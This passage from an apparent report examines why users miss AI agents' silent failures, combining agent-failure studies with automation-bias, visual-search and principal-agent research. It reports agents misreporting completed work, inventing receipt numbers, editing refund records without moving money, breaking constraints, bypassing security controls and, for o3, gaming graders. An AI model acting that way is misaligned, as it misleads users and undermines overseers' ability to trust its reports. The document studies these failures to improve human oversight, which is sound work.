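Some accounts describe how people discovered the failures. One user learned only later that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged despite reporting otherwise. In another case, which the researchers composed from real posts, an agent was processing customer refunds when the company changed the keys to its payment system. The agent treated the resulting errors as a glitch and began editing the refund records directly, so the records showed refunds although no money had moved. The problem surfaced only because of a routine audit, which took place whether or not anyone suspected the agent.

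In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyzed 20,574 coding sessions, some of which also appear in SWE-chat, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 38% of these, the agent had broken an explicit constraint, and in 23% it had misreported its own work. In a typical misreport, the agent said that an upload or a test had succeeded, and the developer replied that it hadn't.

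Objections per turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but a larger share of them concerned misreporting. This increase may partly reflect a shift toward command-line sessions, where misreporting is more common. The increase isn't statistically clear within command-line or code-editor sessions taken separately.

Tang and colleagues also found that a visible fix nearly always depended on the developer. Most conversations never show whether the problem was solved, but of the 1,504 episodes that do, 91% needed the developer to object first, and the agent corrected itself in only 3%. These figures partly reflect the method. The study counted an episode only if the developer objected, so it would normally miss an error that the agent fixed before anyone complained.

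### The failures that never reach the data

Complaints on Reddit and objections in a conversation capture only the failures that someone noticed. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the data also leave out mistakes that developers repaired without mentioning them. They add that some kinds of failure are missed more often than others because they are less likely to provoke a complaint.

Complaint counts can understate failures that users rarely notice. Suppose that agents leave 100 obvious gaps in their work and invent results in another 100 cases. Users notice 90 of the gaps and 10 of the inventions, and complain about half of what they notice. They make 45 complaints about gaps and 5 about inventions, so inventions are half of the failures but a tenth of the complaints. The 1.9% for shortcuts in MANDATE could therefore mean that shortcuts are rare, or that users rarely discover them.

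Trends in complaints are also ambiguous, because a fall may mean that agents have improved or that their failures have become harder to see. A tool that helped users notice more failures would make agents look worse, at least for a while.

Comparisons between groups of users are also unreliable. Tang and colleagues found 0.132 episodes per turn among developers who worked with the agent in a code editor, and 0.051 among those who used it from the command line, where people tend to hand over broader jobs. Agents may do better when left alone, but developers who hand over a whole job also see less of the work, so they would object less often even if the agent made just as many mistakes.

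Measures of success can have the same bias. In its study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic couldn't observe what happened after a session ended, so it had a model judge success from the transcript, using evidence such as passing tests and the user's confirmation. A shop owner who wrongly believed the agent's claim that "all 200 matched" and thanked it would produce a transcript that looked like a success.

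That study does provide rare data on non-experts. It rates users by their expertise at the task rather than their profession, so an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which reconciliation rules a script must follow counts as an expert. Novices' sessions reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

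The rating depended partly on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so "experts" were unsurprisingly better at getting a session back on course. More importantly, only visible trouble counted, such as an error message, a failed test or a frustrated user. The figures suggest that novices struggle to recover from failures they can see, but transcripts can't show how often they miss failures without such signs.

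### Which failures people expect to miss

In July and August 2026, Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users directly about agent failures. Each participant first tried to recall a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 described a specific failure, and the participants' answers covered just 14 of the 23 categories. Each participant then read short scenarios illustrating five categories and said whether they had experienced anything similar. For every category, at least one participant reported a similar experience.

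The results bore almost no relation to what people had recalled unaided or to what Reddit users complained about most:

| Failure | Share of Reddit failure instances | Participants who had experienced it |
|---|---|---|
| Running on without progress | 15.4% | 11 of 17 |
| Sounding more certain than justified | 3.6% | 13 of 17 |
| Exposing private information | 2.5% | 1 of 14 |
| Shortcuts | 1.9% | 4 of 17 |
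| Agreeing with the user against the evidence | 1.4% | 15 of 17 |
| Excessive flattery or apology | 1.3% | 13 of 16 |
| Bypassing security controls | 1.3% | 5 of 17 |

No participant mentioned flattery when asked to recall a failure. Asking people whether an agent has ever let them down will miss many failures, even ones they noticed at the time.

Participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it was to notice, on a five-point scale. They tended to expect more serious categories to be harder to notice. The correlation between the rankings for seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 means exact opposites and 0 means unrelated. Categories rated both serious and hard to notice included bypassing security controls, taking consequential actions without asking, and misreporting what the agent had done.

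If these ratings are accurate, users are worst at catching the most serious failures. However, the ratings are opinions, and participants did not have to detect any failures themselves. Each participant read a failure's name and definition and then a story in which it happened, so they already knew what the problem was when they judged how noticeable it would be. They may also have rated some failures as serious because they could imagine missing them. Finding out what people actually miss requires an experiment in which the researchers know where the faults are, like the one by Dissanayake and colleagues.

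Participants who had experienced a failure rated it 0.60 points less serious and 0.48 points easier to notice than those who thought it plausible but hadn't experienced it. They were also 0.87 points more willing to delegate similar tasks again.

Experience may teach people what to look for, but the comparison, like the complaints, misses failures that people never noticed. The survey asked participants who said they had experienced a failure how easy it *was* to notice, and asked everyone else how easy it *would be*. Someone whose agent had misled them without their finding out would be in the second group. More participants had experienced the categories that they considered easier to notice (a correlation of 0.46), as one would expect if people fail to notice many of the quieter failures.

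### What people change afterward

The survey also asked participants what they had done, or would do, after each failure. The most common long-term remedy, at 36%, was to change the instructions they gave the agent. Participants tended to restrict the agent's permissions after it overstepped its authority, and to start checking its work by hand after false reports and shortcuts.

New instructions take little effort to write and may well prevent some failures, but they don't help the user notice when the agent ignores them. Ignored instructions were the second most common complaint on Reddit. If the shop owner added "never make up a receipt number" to the request, she would be no better able to tell whether the agent had complied.

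Checking by hand addresses the problem, and programmers have good tools for it. One participant, whose agent had changed more than it should have, began routinely reviewing the "diff", a display of every line that differs between the old and new versions of a file, "rather than trusting the agent's summary". The shop owner could similarly check the spreadsheet's version history, but it would show 200 new receipt numbers without indicating which 20 the agent had invented.

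## Why people check less when automation usually works

A user who has caught an agent in a false report may start checking its work by hand, but may stop over the next twenty jobs, most of which will probably be fine. Psychologists began studying this problem long before AI agents existed, mainly in pilots, plant operators and students in flight simulators. They distinguish complacency, which is reduced monitoring of automation that has worked well so far, from automation bias, which is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of seeking and weighing other evidence. A shop owner who no longer opens the finished expense sheet is complacent. If the owner opens it, sees an odd row and accepts it because the agent reported "all 200 matched", that is automation bias.

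### The operator's impossible task

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants where a computer runs the process and a human operator watches for trouble. A company automates a process because the computer does it better than the operator, but then relies on the operator to check the computer's work. The computer works faster and takes more into account, so the operator can't follow its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If the company bought the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, the operator may not be able to judge that either, and Bainbridge called the monitoring "an impossible task".

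Many people who delegate to an agent are in the same position, because they hand over what they can't do well themselves. The shop owner's work is easier to check than most, since anyone can compare a receipt with a row in a spreadsheet. But Bainbridge also pointed out that knowledge fades without use, and that the plants of the time relied on the skills of monitors who had once run the process by hand. An owner learns which supplier never sends a receipt by spending years matching them, so a new owner who has always left that job to an agent won't know.

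People who know what to look for can still miss it. Bainbridge cited experiments from 1950 in which even highly motivated people couldn't watch a display for more than about half an hour without losing attention when very little happened on it. A classic remedy was to make operators log the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", and warned that a controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is out of control. An agent that fills 20 gaps with plausible receipt numbers hides a fault in much the same way.

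*Ironies of Automation* argues from industrial experience and earlier studies, but in 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested complacency directly. Their participants had several tasks to handle at once, one of which was automated, and had to notice when the automation failed. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, those with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting failures.

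When monitoring was the only task, however, people detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the automation's reliability varied. So they were able to see the failures, but when they had other work to do, they stopped checking automation that had given them no trouble. This is a problem for delegation, because people usually delegate because they have other things to do.

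### A computer that was right 94% of the time

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had an automated aid with people who didn't. According to Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, eighty undergraduates used a simulated flight display one at a time. They had to follow a moving target with a joystick, press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and press other buttons when gauges went into the red. Half also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

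Each student flew eight flights of just over eight minutes, with 100 events in total. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that all the other instruments were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the 6 the aid didn't announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
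| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | (none given) |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it didn't announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Skitka calls these omission errors, where people fail to notice a problem because the aid didn't detect it. Commission errors, where people follow a wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it, were more common. Students followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although they could have caught each one by glancing at the gauges or the map. Almost a quarter of the students followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

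The shop owner could make both kinds of error. The agent doesn't warn about the 20 missing receipts, so the owner may fail to notice them, which would be an omission error. Filing the tax return because the agent reported "all 200 matched" would be a commission error.

If every event counts equally, the aid still improved the students' results overall, because it helped more on the 88 ordinary events than it hurt on the other 12. By the same figures, if each of those 12 had mattered about twice as much as an ordinary event, the students without the aid would have done better overall. Whether relying on an aid is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on how serious its failures are.

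The students didn't watch the gauges closely enough, even though they thought the aid missed more events than it did. It announced events 94% of the time, and their average estimate was 81%. They didn't seem to be saving their effort for something else, since they were no better with the joystick than the students without the aid and found the experiment just as hard. Telling users that agents make mistakes, as most chatbots do in small print, probably won't get them to check.

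### Looking without taking it in

The experiment doesn't show whether the students ignored the gauges or looked at them and followed the aid anyway. In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argue that both happen. Someone busy with other tasks may never look at the evidence that would expose a failure, while someone else may look at it without really taking it in because the aid has already provided an answer. Parasuraman and Manzey see complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people direct their attention when a machine seems to be handling a task.

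A reminder to open the spreadsheet might help an owner who wasn't going to look, but it won't help one who scrolls through all 200 rows expecting them to be matched and overlooks any that aren't.

People may not remember accurately what they checked. In a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. When the pilots explained their decisions afterward, they were likely to "remember" seeing signs they had expected but that hadn't been there. A user who says an agent's receipts looked fine may be sincerely mistaken in the same way, so surveys of how carefully people check agents deserve some suspicion.

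### Why people miss rare faults even when they look

Checking an agent's work partly means looking for problems that usually aren't there. People miss a larger share of what they're looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner made the effect well known with *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), in which they asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, report that many later experiments have found similar increases in the miss rate, from around 10% to 30–40%, just from making targets rarer.

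Mitroff and Biggs also found evidence outside the laboratory. For *The ultra-rare-item effect*, they used millions of searches from a game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. Of the 78 illegal items, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted these only 27% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Part of this gap may exist because players had few chances to learn what the rarest items looked like. The same would apply to people checking an agent's work, since few have seen enough invented receipts to know what one looks like.

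Caruso and colleagues describe two thresholds that psychologists usually use to explain this effect. One is how long a person searches before deciding there is nothing to find. The other is how much evidence the person needs before deciding something is a target. When targets are rare, people tend to demand more evidence, so they dismiss more real ones. The shop owner who can't find the receipt for row 187 might do this by assuming it is in another folder. That guess is sensible if 199 out of 200 receipts are usually fine, but it is likely to be wrong on a day when the agent has invented 20.

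A recent experiment suggests a simpler cause, mind wandering. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people from the general population each searched for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times. The T was present on 10% of trials for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the trials, participants reported whether they had just been thinking about the search or about something else. They were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare.

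The result surprised the researchers. It relies on people's reports of their own thoughts, and mind wandering can't be assigned at random. Still, it fits the experience of checking row after row of correct entries. If it holds up, an owner might do better to check attentively for ten minutes than to scroll for an hour.

The low-prevalence effect is hard to get rid of. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several remedies that didn't work, including making people wait before they answer, showing them half of the items at a time, and using an eye tracker to show them which areas they hadn't looked at. Recording people on video improved their detection overall but didn't change the effect. Results are mixed on whether having a second person repeat the search helps.

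Planting extra targets helps. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 102 students did 250 searches, 10% of which contained a target. When they were also given 50 extra searches, with many more targets and with feedback, the students found more targets in the original 250. Airports already do something similar by projecting fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags, although mainly to train and monitor staff.

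In later experiments, however, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real ones. The extra targets seemed to make people look for those features rather than search more thoroughly. So practice with invented receipts might help an agent's user find others like them, but it probably wouldn't help the user notice that the agent had attached a genuine receipt to the wrong line.

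### Experience, warnings and practice with failures

Professionals have the same problems. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe use the low-prevalence effect to explain why some cancers go unnoticed in breast cancer screening (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, 2013), and Becker and colleagues cite evidence that trained airport screeners are susceptible too. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in both beginners and experts, and concluded that practice doesn't cure complacency. Experts are better at recognizing a fault, but only if they are paying attention.

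Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, which seems too strong. In an experiment comparing two-person crews with people working alone, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training specifically about automation bias reduced commission errors. It didn't reduce omission errors, and neither did working with a second person.

One plausible reason is that a wrong instruction gives people an occasion to remember their training, whereas a missing warning doesn't. If so, a lesson such as "don't take the agent's word for it" might help the shop owner question the claim "all 200 matched", but would be less likely to help if the report didn't mention the missing receipts.

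Experiencing failures seems to get people to check more than hearing about them does. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, gave 24 people an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated process-control system, and recorded how much of the relevant information they looked up before accepting a diagnosis. Those who had encountered wrong diagnoses during training checked more than those who hadn't, but their checks were still incomplete. The experiment was small and tested people soon after their training. It can't show whether the effect would last through months of good results, or whether an ordinary user's own bad experiences with agents would have the same effect.

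Feeling responsible might also make people check more. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. But when the researchers tried to create accountability experimentally, it had no significant effect. Perhaps careful pilots feel more accountable. A notice telling users that they are responsible for reviewing the work may protect the company more than it protects them.

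A randomized trial found similar problems with advice from a language model. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. One group got correct advice from ChatGPT, while the other got advice with errors that the researchers had inserted in three of the six cases. Diagnostic accuracy was about 85% in the first group and 73% in the second.

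The physicians had the skill to evaluate the advice, and the cases stayed in front of them, unlike a needle that moves back out of the red. They still did worse with bad advice than the comparison group did with good advice. Because no group worked without advice, the trial doesn't show that the misled physicians would have done better alone. The physicians also made the final decision themselves, while someone who delegates a whole job may not realize there was a decision to make.

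### When a check pays

Checking less can be reasonable. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* points out that looking hard for lions makes sense on the Serengeti but not in Minneapolis. Too much checking can also cancel the benefit of automation. Bainbridge cites a study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help because they still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer.

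A simple rule captures the trade-off. Let *p* be the chance that a job contains a silent failure, *d* the chance that a check reveals it, *L* the loss that the user avoids by finding it, and *c* the cost of the check, including the user's time. The check pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose that 2% of jobs contain a silent failure, and that finding one saves $500. Even a perfect check is then worth only $10 per job (0.02 × $500). If a check takes 12 minutes and the user's time is worth $30 an hour, it costs $6. That is more than the check is worth if it reveals 40% of failures ($4), but less than it is worth if it reveals 90% ($9).

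| | Non-expert (*d* = 0.4) | Expert (*d* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the check | $4 | $9 |
| Cost of the check | $6 | $6 |
| Average cost per job without checking | $10 | $10 |
| Average cost per job with checking | $12 | $7 |
| Check pays if silent failures exceed | 3% of jobs | 1.3% of jobs |

Checking is worthwhile for the expert but not for the non-expert, although they use the same agent and face the same risk. It is reasonable for the non-expert to skip the check, but that leaves them with the full $10 average loss, while the expert gets the total down to $7. Persuading the non-expert to check anyway would raise their total to $12 per job. A better check would help, and so would a cheaper one. If it took three minutes, or $1.50, even the weak check would save more than it costs.

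When *d* is low, a clean result is also less reassuring than it feels. A check that finds nothing lowers the chance of a silent failure from 2% to 0.2% for the expert, but only to 1.2% for the non-expert. *d* can also be zero, as it is when the shop owner only counts the filled rows.

The rule only works if the user has a decent estimate of *p*, which is hard to get. Most people would base it on how often they have noticed the agent failing, which leaves out the failures they missed. Suppose an agent fails silently in 10% of jobs and the user's usual glance catches a fifth of these failures, so the user sees a failure in 2% of jobs. A thorough check with a *d* of 0.9 then appears to be worth $9 but is really worth $45. If it costs $15, the user will skip it, believing it costs more than it is worth.

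A long run of good results doesn't prove that an agent is reliable. If 6% of jobs contain a silent failure, a user whose checks catch all of them has about a 5% chance of finding no failures in 50 jobs. For a user whose checks catch 40%, the chance is about 30%. That user could easily conclude that the agent is reliable and stop checking, although each check would be worth $12. Once they stop, they find even fewer failures, and their estimate of *p* falls further. Silent failures don't interrupt this decline, though a visible one may prompt the user to look more closely again.

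Checking less is reasonable if the agent rarely fails and the user has good evidence of that. It becomes complacency when failures seem rare because the user has stopped looking, or because the evidence comes from easier work. For example, a user might learn to trust an agent on short emails and then give it 200 receipts to process, a long, repetitive job like those in OverclaimBench.

The rule leaves out what the user learns about *p* by checking. A check on the first few jobs, or the first job of a new kind, can therefore be worth doing even if it costs more than *p* × *d* × *L*. Each check adds less useful information as evidence builds up, so it makes sense to check a lot at first and less later. How much the user learns also depends on how good the check is, and the owner learns almost nothing from glancing at a full column ten times.

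People may not weigh *L* properly either. In the rule, halving the chance of a failure has the same effect as halving the loss. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes experiments in which some targets appeared more often and others earned a larger reward. When the two conflicted, frequency affected how people searched more than reward did. Larger rewards still helped people find rare targets, so stakes do matter. But a user who follows the same pattern will check too little when failures are rare but cause large losses, as with a tax return.

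### From dials to finished work

The classic experiments measured how people watch a process while it runs. In Skitka's simulator, a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, so a student who looked away at the wrong moment could no longer catch the problem. A finished spreadsheet doesn't change, so its owner can check it later or go over it with an accountant. The half-hour limit on watching a quiet display therefore matters less for reviewing finished work, unless the review is long and dull.

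The finding about competing tasks probably carries over better to AI agents. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, but became complacent when they had other tasks too. A user who glances at an agent's final report between two meetings is closer to the second condition than one who sets aside time only to review its work.

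In other ways, agents make the user's job harder. The students could tell whether a gauge was in the red just by looking at it, which is why those without an aid missed only 3% of the events. For them, *d* was close to 1, so catching a failure depended almost entirely on whether they looked. With an agent, a user can look and still miss the failure, because invented receipt numbers look just like real ones. An agent can also end its work with a summary saying that it completed every step, whereas the students' aid gave no such assurance at the end of a flight.

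If the shop owner checked about 59% of the time, as the students with the aid seem to have done, and each check revealed 40% of the faults present, the owner would catch about 24% of all faults (0.59 × 0.4). This is only an illustration, because nobody has shown that the 59% applies to expense sheets. But it suggests that the dial experiments understate how often people miss an agent's faults, because the experiments mostly leave out faults that people look at and don't recognize.

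## What management and economics say about delegating work one cannot watch

A shop owner who gives 200 receipts to a human bookkeeper has much the same problem as one who gives them to an AI agent. The owner gets back a full sheet but can't tell how the bookkeeper filled it. Economists have studied such arrangements since around 1970. They call the person who delegates the "principal" and the person who does the work the "agent", but this section uses "worker" for the latter to avoid confusion with AI agents.

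### What a result reveals about hidden work

When an owner hires a bookkeeper, the result the owner sees depends partly on the bookkeeper's effort and partly on luck. A careless bookkeeper may go unnoticed because nobody asks for the receipts. Economists call this unobserved effort "hidden action". Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, uses the example of a repairman whose effort affects how long a machine runs before it breaks down. Some breakdowns start in a part the repairman doesn't control, so an owner who finds out which part failed can judge the repairman more fairly than one who knows only that the machine stopped.

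The paper's main result, the informativeness principle, is that extra information like this is worth using in a worker's contract if, and only if, it adds to what the outcome already shows about what the worker did. Holmström's Nobel Prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), illustrates the "only if" with insurance. A break-in is some evidence that the customer took too few precautions. If precautions affect only whether burglars get in, not how much damage they do, the size of the loss adds no further evidence.

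A made-up example with two outcomes shows the arithmetic. Suppose the accountant either queries the expense sheet or doesn't, and queries 5% of sheets from careful bookkeepers and 20% from careless ones. A sheet without a query is then only about 1.2 times as likely to come from a careful bookkeeper as from a careless one (95% ÷ 80%), so it is weak evidence of care. Now suppose the owner also picks one row at random and looks for the receipt. It turns up 99% of the time if the bookkeeper was careful and 90% of the time if not. If the two signals are otherwise unrelated, the owner can multiply the ratios:

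| Careful compared with careless | Receipt found | Receipt missing |
|---|---|---|
| No query from the accountant | 1.3 times as likely | 0.12 times as likely |
| Query from the accountant | 0.28 times as likely | 0.025 times as likely |

One missing receipt is stronger evidence than the accountant's silence, because the two together are more than eight times as likely with a careless bookkeeper as with a careful one. But if careful and careless bookkeepers both always write "all 200 matched", that sentence has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, and the owner learns nothing from it. A final report is informative only to the extent that a worker who skipped part of the job would be less likely to write it.

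In Holmström's model, the person delegating the work compares how likely the observed results would be if the worker had made an effort with how likely they would be otherwise. The worker gets a bonus when the evidence favors effort and a penalty when it doesn't. The user of an AI agent can't set its pay but can use the same comparison to work out what happened.

Any free, informative signal has some value, however noisy, and Holmström concludes that even casual supervision can help. The principle doesn't establish how much it helps, though, and Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb show that the gains from more precise information about a worker can fall toward zero. Holmström also suggests reducing checks by investigating only after a bad outcome or at random. Waiting for a bad outcome is no use against a silent failure, since a sheet with 20 invented receipts looks like a good outcome.

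### Judging the result or the method

A principal can judge a worker by the outcome or by the behavior that led to it. *Agency Theory* (Eisenhardt, 1989) reviews when each makes sense. Outcomes are a good basis when they are easy to measure and depend little on luck. Behavior is a better basis when the principal can specify the right steps in advance, as with a cashier but not with the founder of a technology company. Judging by behavior is also easier if the principal has an information system that shows what the worker does, or has known the worker for a long time.

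Firms seem to follow this logic. In one study of electronics companies that Eisenhardt reviews, the difficulty of measuring results best predicted whether a company employed its own sales force instead of using outside representatives. Eisenhardt's own studies of shops found that similar factors predicted whether salespeople earned a salary or a commission. These studies show how firms choose but don't directly test whether the choice was efficient.

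A non-expert who uses an AI agent may be able to judge one, both or neither:

| Task | Can the user judge the outcome? | Can the user specify the right steps? |
|---|---|---|
| Book a table for four on Friday | Yes, by calling the restaurant | Yes, but it hardly matters |
| Match 200 receipts | Not at a glance | Yes: open each receipt and copy its number |
| Choose the best tax treatment for a van | Perhaps never | No |

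The owner would do better to ask how the agent arrived at the numbers for the receipts than to check only that the column is full, but neither approach works for the van without help.

Paying workers by results makes them bear a risk, because results depend partly on luck, and most workers want compensation for that risk. An AI agent has no income to lose, so the user can judge it by results without this drawback. But a lucky result can still mislead the user, as it did when the agent that used a single fruit fly to represent a whole group got acceptable numbers.

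### When only part of the job shows

Most jobs have several parts, and some are easier to measure than others. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, show that paying for the measured part can make the rest worse. In their opening example, contracts for commercial buildings often reward finishing on time, but home remodeling contracts rarely do, even though delays are common and miserable for the homeowner. They argue this is because commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality, while homeowners mostly can't.

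In one economic model, a contractor divides work between something measurable, such as speed, and something that isn't, such as attention to detail. The contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how it is divided. If the homeowner adds a bonus for speed, only extra time spent on speed earns more money, so the contractor puts every hour into speed. If a job without any attention to detail is worthless, the best bonus is therefore zero, even when the contractor doesn't mind risk.

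The result is so stark because the model treats an hour on one part of the job as a perfect substitute for an hour on the other. If the parts compete less for the worker's time, the best bonus may be smaller rather than zero. Either way, a principal can get more of what they can't measure well by finding a better measure or by rewarding the measured part less.

Besides neglecting work that isn't measured, workers can fake the results that are. Holmström gives the example of Wells Fargo, a US bank that set its branch managers tough sales targets and measured their performance daily. Some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts counted toward bonuses but brought the bank only about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. In Atlanta, where schools were under pressure to raise test scores, an investigation found cheating on a 2009 test at 44 of 56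 schools. Teachers and principals had corrected students' answers.

A teacher can take a shortcut by drilling only what is on the test, or can change students' answers, which is closer to fabricating completion. An agent can fill in the shop owner's column by either method. OpenAI gives a similar explanation for the false claims of its o3 model, saying that its graders rewarded attempts that looked successful.

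The theory also suggests that the owner should be careful about demanding a number in every row. Explicitly allowing the agent to leave a row blank would remove some of the pressure to fill the whole column. This may not be enough, because an instruction doesn't reward the agent as a wage would, and agents sometimes ignore instructions.

### Paying an expert you can't judge

In simple models of hidden action, the principal can recognize a good result, but non-experts often can't. Buyers can judge clothes before they pay and wine after they drink it, but they may never be able to tell whether a car repair was the one they needed. Economists call goods and services like the repair credence goods. The seller both diagnoses the problem and sells the solution, and Kerschbamer and Sutter note in their survey of experiments, *The Economics of Credence Goods*, that the buyer has to rely on the seller's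 honesty. This is probably the closest economic model of a non-expert using an AI agent, which decides what the job requires, does the work and then describes what it did.

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes three ways a seller can cheat. A dishonest mechanic can undertreat by doing too little to fix the car, overtreat by replacing parts that were fine, or overcharge by billing for a new filter he didn't install. An AI agent undertreats when it takes a shortcut and overtreats when it exceeds the scope of the task. When it overclaims by reporting more work than it did, this resembles overcharging, although the agent gains no money.

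Dulleck and colleagues tested two protections in a laboratory experiment with 936 students. Groups of four buyers and four sellers traded for 16 rounds. In each round, a buyer had an even chance of needing a cheap or an expensive treatment, and only the seller found out which. The cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and the expensive one 6, and a sufficient treatment was worth 10 points to the buyer. Under "liability", sellers had to provide a sufficient treatment. Under "verifiability", they had to charge for the treatment they provided.

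| | Neither | Liability | Verifiability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who traded | 45% | 82% | 50% | 82% |
| Possible gains from trade achieved | 18% | 84% | 16% | 81% |
| Undertreatment, when the buyer needed the expensive treatment | 53% | ruled out | 60% | ruled out |
| Overcharging, when it was possible | 88% | 75% | ruled out | ruled out |

In theory, either protection should have been enough. Under verifiability, sellers should have set prices that gave them the same profit on both treatments, which would have removed the temptation to cheat and attracted buyers. They did this only about 4% of the time. Most often, they charged 6 points for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, making profits of 4 and 2 points, and most sellers provided the more profitable treatment.

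Verifiability lets a buyer see what the seller did, but not what the buyer needed. A trace of an AI agent's work is similar, because a shop owner who can see every step may still not know which steps are missing. The 60% figure can't be applied to AI agents, though, because they don't set prices.

Market pressure did not replace liability either. When neither protection applied, letting buyers recognize sellers from earlier rounds reduced overcharging from 88% to 62%, but undertreatment stayed about the same. Competition between sellers lowered prices and increased trade, but many sellers still undertreated when they were not liable. Even so, between 16% and 27% of the sellers who could have undertreated gave every buyer the right treatment in all 16 rounds.

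Liability worked so well partly because the experiment's rules made undertreatment impossible. A legal right to compensation would be weaker, since buyers have to notice the problem before they can claim. The students also learned from their earnings whether their treatment had been sufficient. Without liability, 57% of buyers traded again in the round after a sufficient treatment, and 32% did after undertreatment. An owner with 20 invented receipts gets no such feedback and would probably give the agent next year's receipts too.

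### Taxi rides in Athens

Sellers outside the laboratory also respond to how much a buyer seems to know. In *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013) sent undercover passengers on 348 taxi rides along 16 routes in Athens. Some passengers posed as locals and gave only a destination. Others said in Greek that they didn't know the city, and a third group said so in English, which suggested they didn't know the fare rules either.

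*Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas, 2013) reports that drivers hardly ever took locals on detours, while for the other two groups the detours were about twice as long on average. About one in five "foreigners" paid more than the correct fare for the distance, compared with around 5% of the other passengers. Most drivers were honest with everyone.

Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter's *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market* tested, in the same city, whether drivers overcharge more often when the customer has little reason to care about the price. Some passengers mentioned that their employer would pay for the ride, which made overcharging about 13% more likely.

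A request to an AI agent can also reveal how much the user knows. The taxi experiments can't show whether agents work less carefully for people who sound inexperienced, and an agent, unlike a taxi driver, doesn't earn more by doing unnecessary work. But a user who doesn't know the subject may still not notice when the agent goes off task, just as a passenger who doesn't know the city would miss a detour whatever the reason for it.

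Balafoutas advises customers to sound knowledgeable, for example by using a few technical terms with a mechanic. Another suggestion is to ask the mechanic to put the replaced parts in the trunk. This second approach seems more useful with an AI agent because it doesn't rely on making the worker nervous. The user asks for something the worker would already have from doing the job, such as the receipt behind each number.

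### Why bad news travels slowly

Workers often have reasons not to mention problems, even though a principal who can't judge the work may be hoping they will. Holmström's first job, at a large Finnish company, was to collect data from its factories for a model that would help management decide where to invest. The people supplying the data were suspicious and wanted to know which numbers would get their own factory's plans funded.

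People also hold back bad news when they have little to lose. Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this the MUM effect in 1970, from "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they designed their experiment to exclude obvious rewards and punishments for the messenger and any specified role relationship between messenger and recipient. Their finding is therefore evidence of a general reluctance to share bad news, and a subordinate may also worry about pay and promotion.

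The effect even appears between strangers. In *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers "lost" postcards on public transportation in five European cities. People returned more of the cards with good news than with bad news, but only when the news was important, and not in Madrid. People may hold back bad news out of kindness. *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, a later experiment with 309 people, found that the reluctance fit a private fear of distressing the recipient better than a concern about how they would look.

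An AI agent can leave out bad news without feeling embarrassed, because its training may have rewarded it for sounding as if it had finished the work. The owner then gets the same incomplete account that an embarrassed bookkeeper would give.

### What silence means

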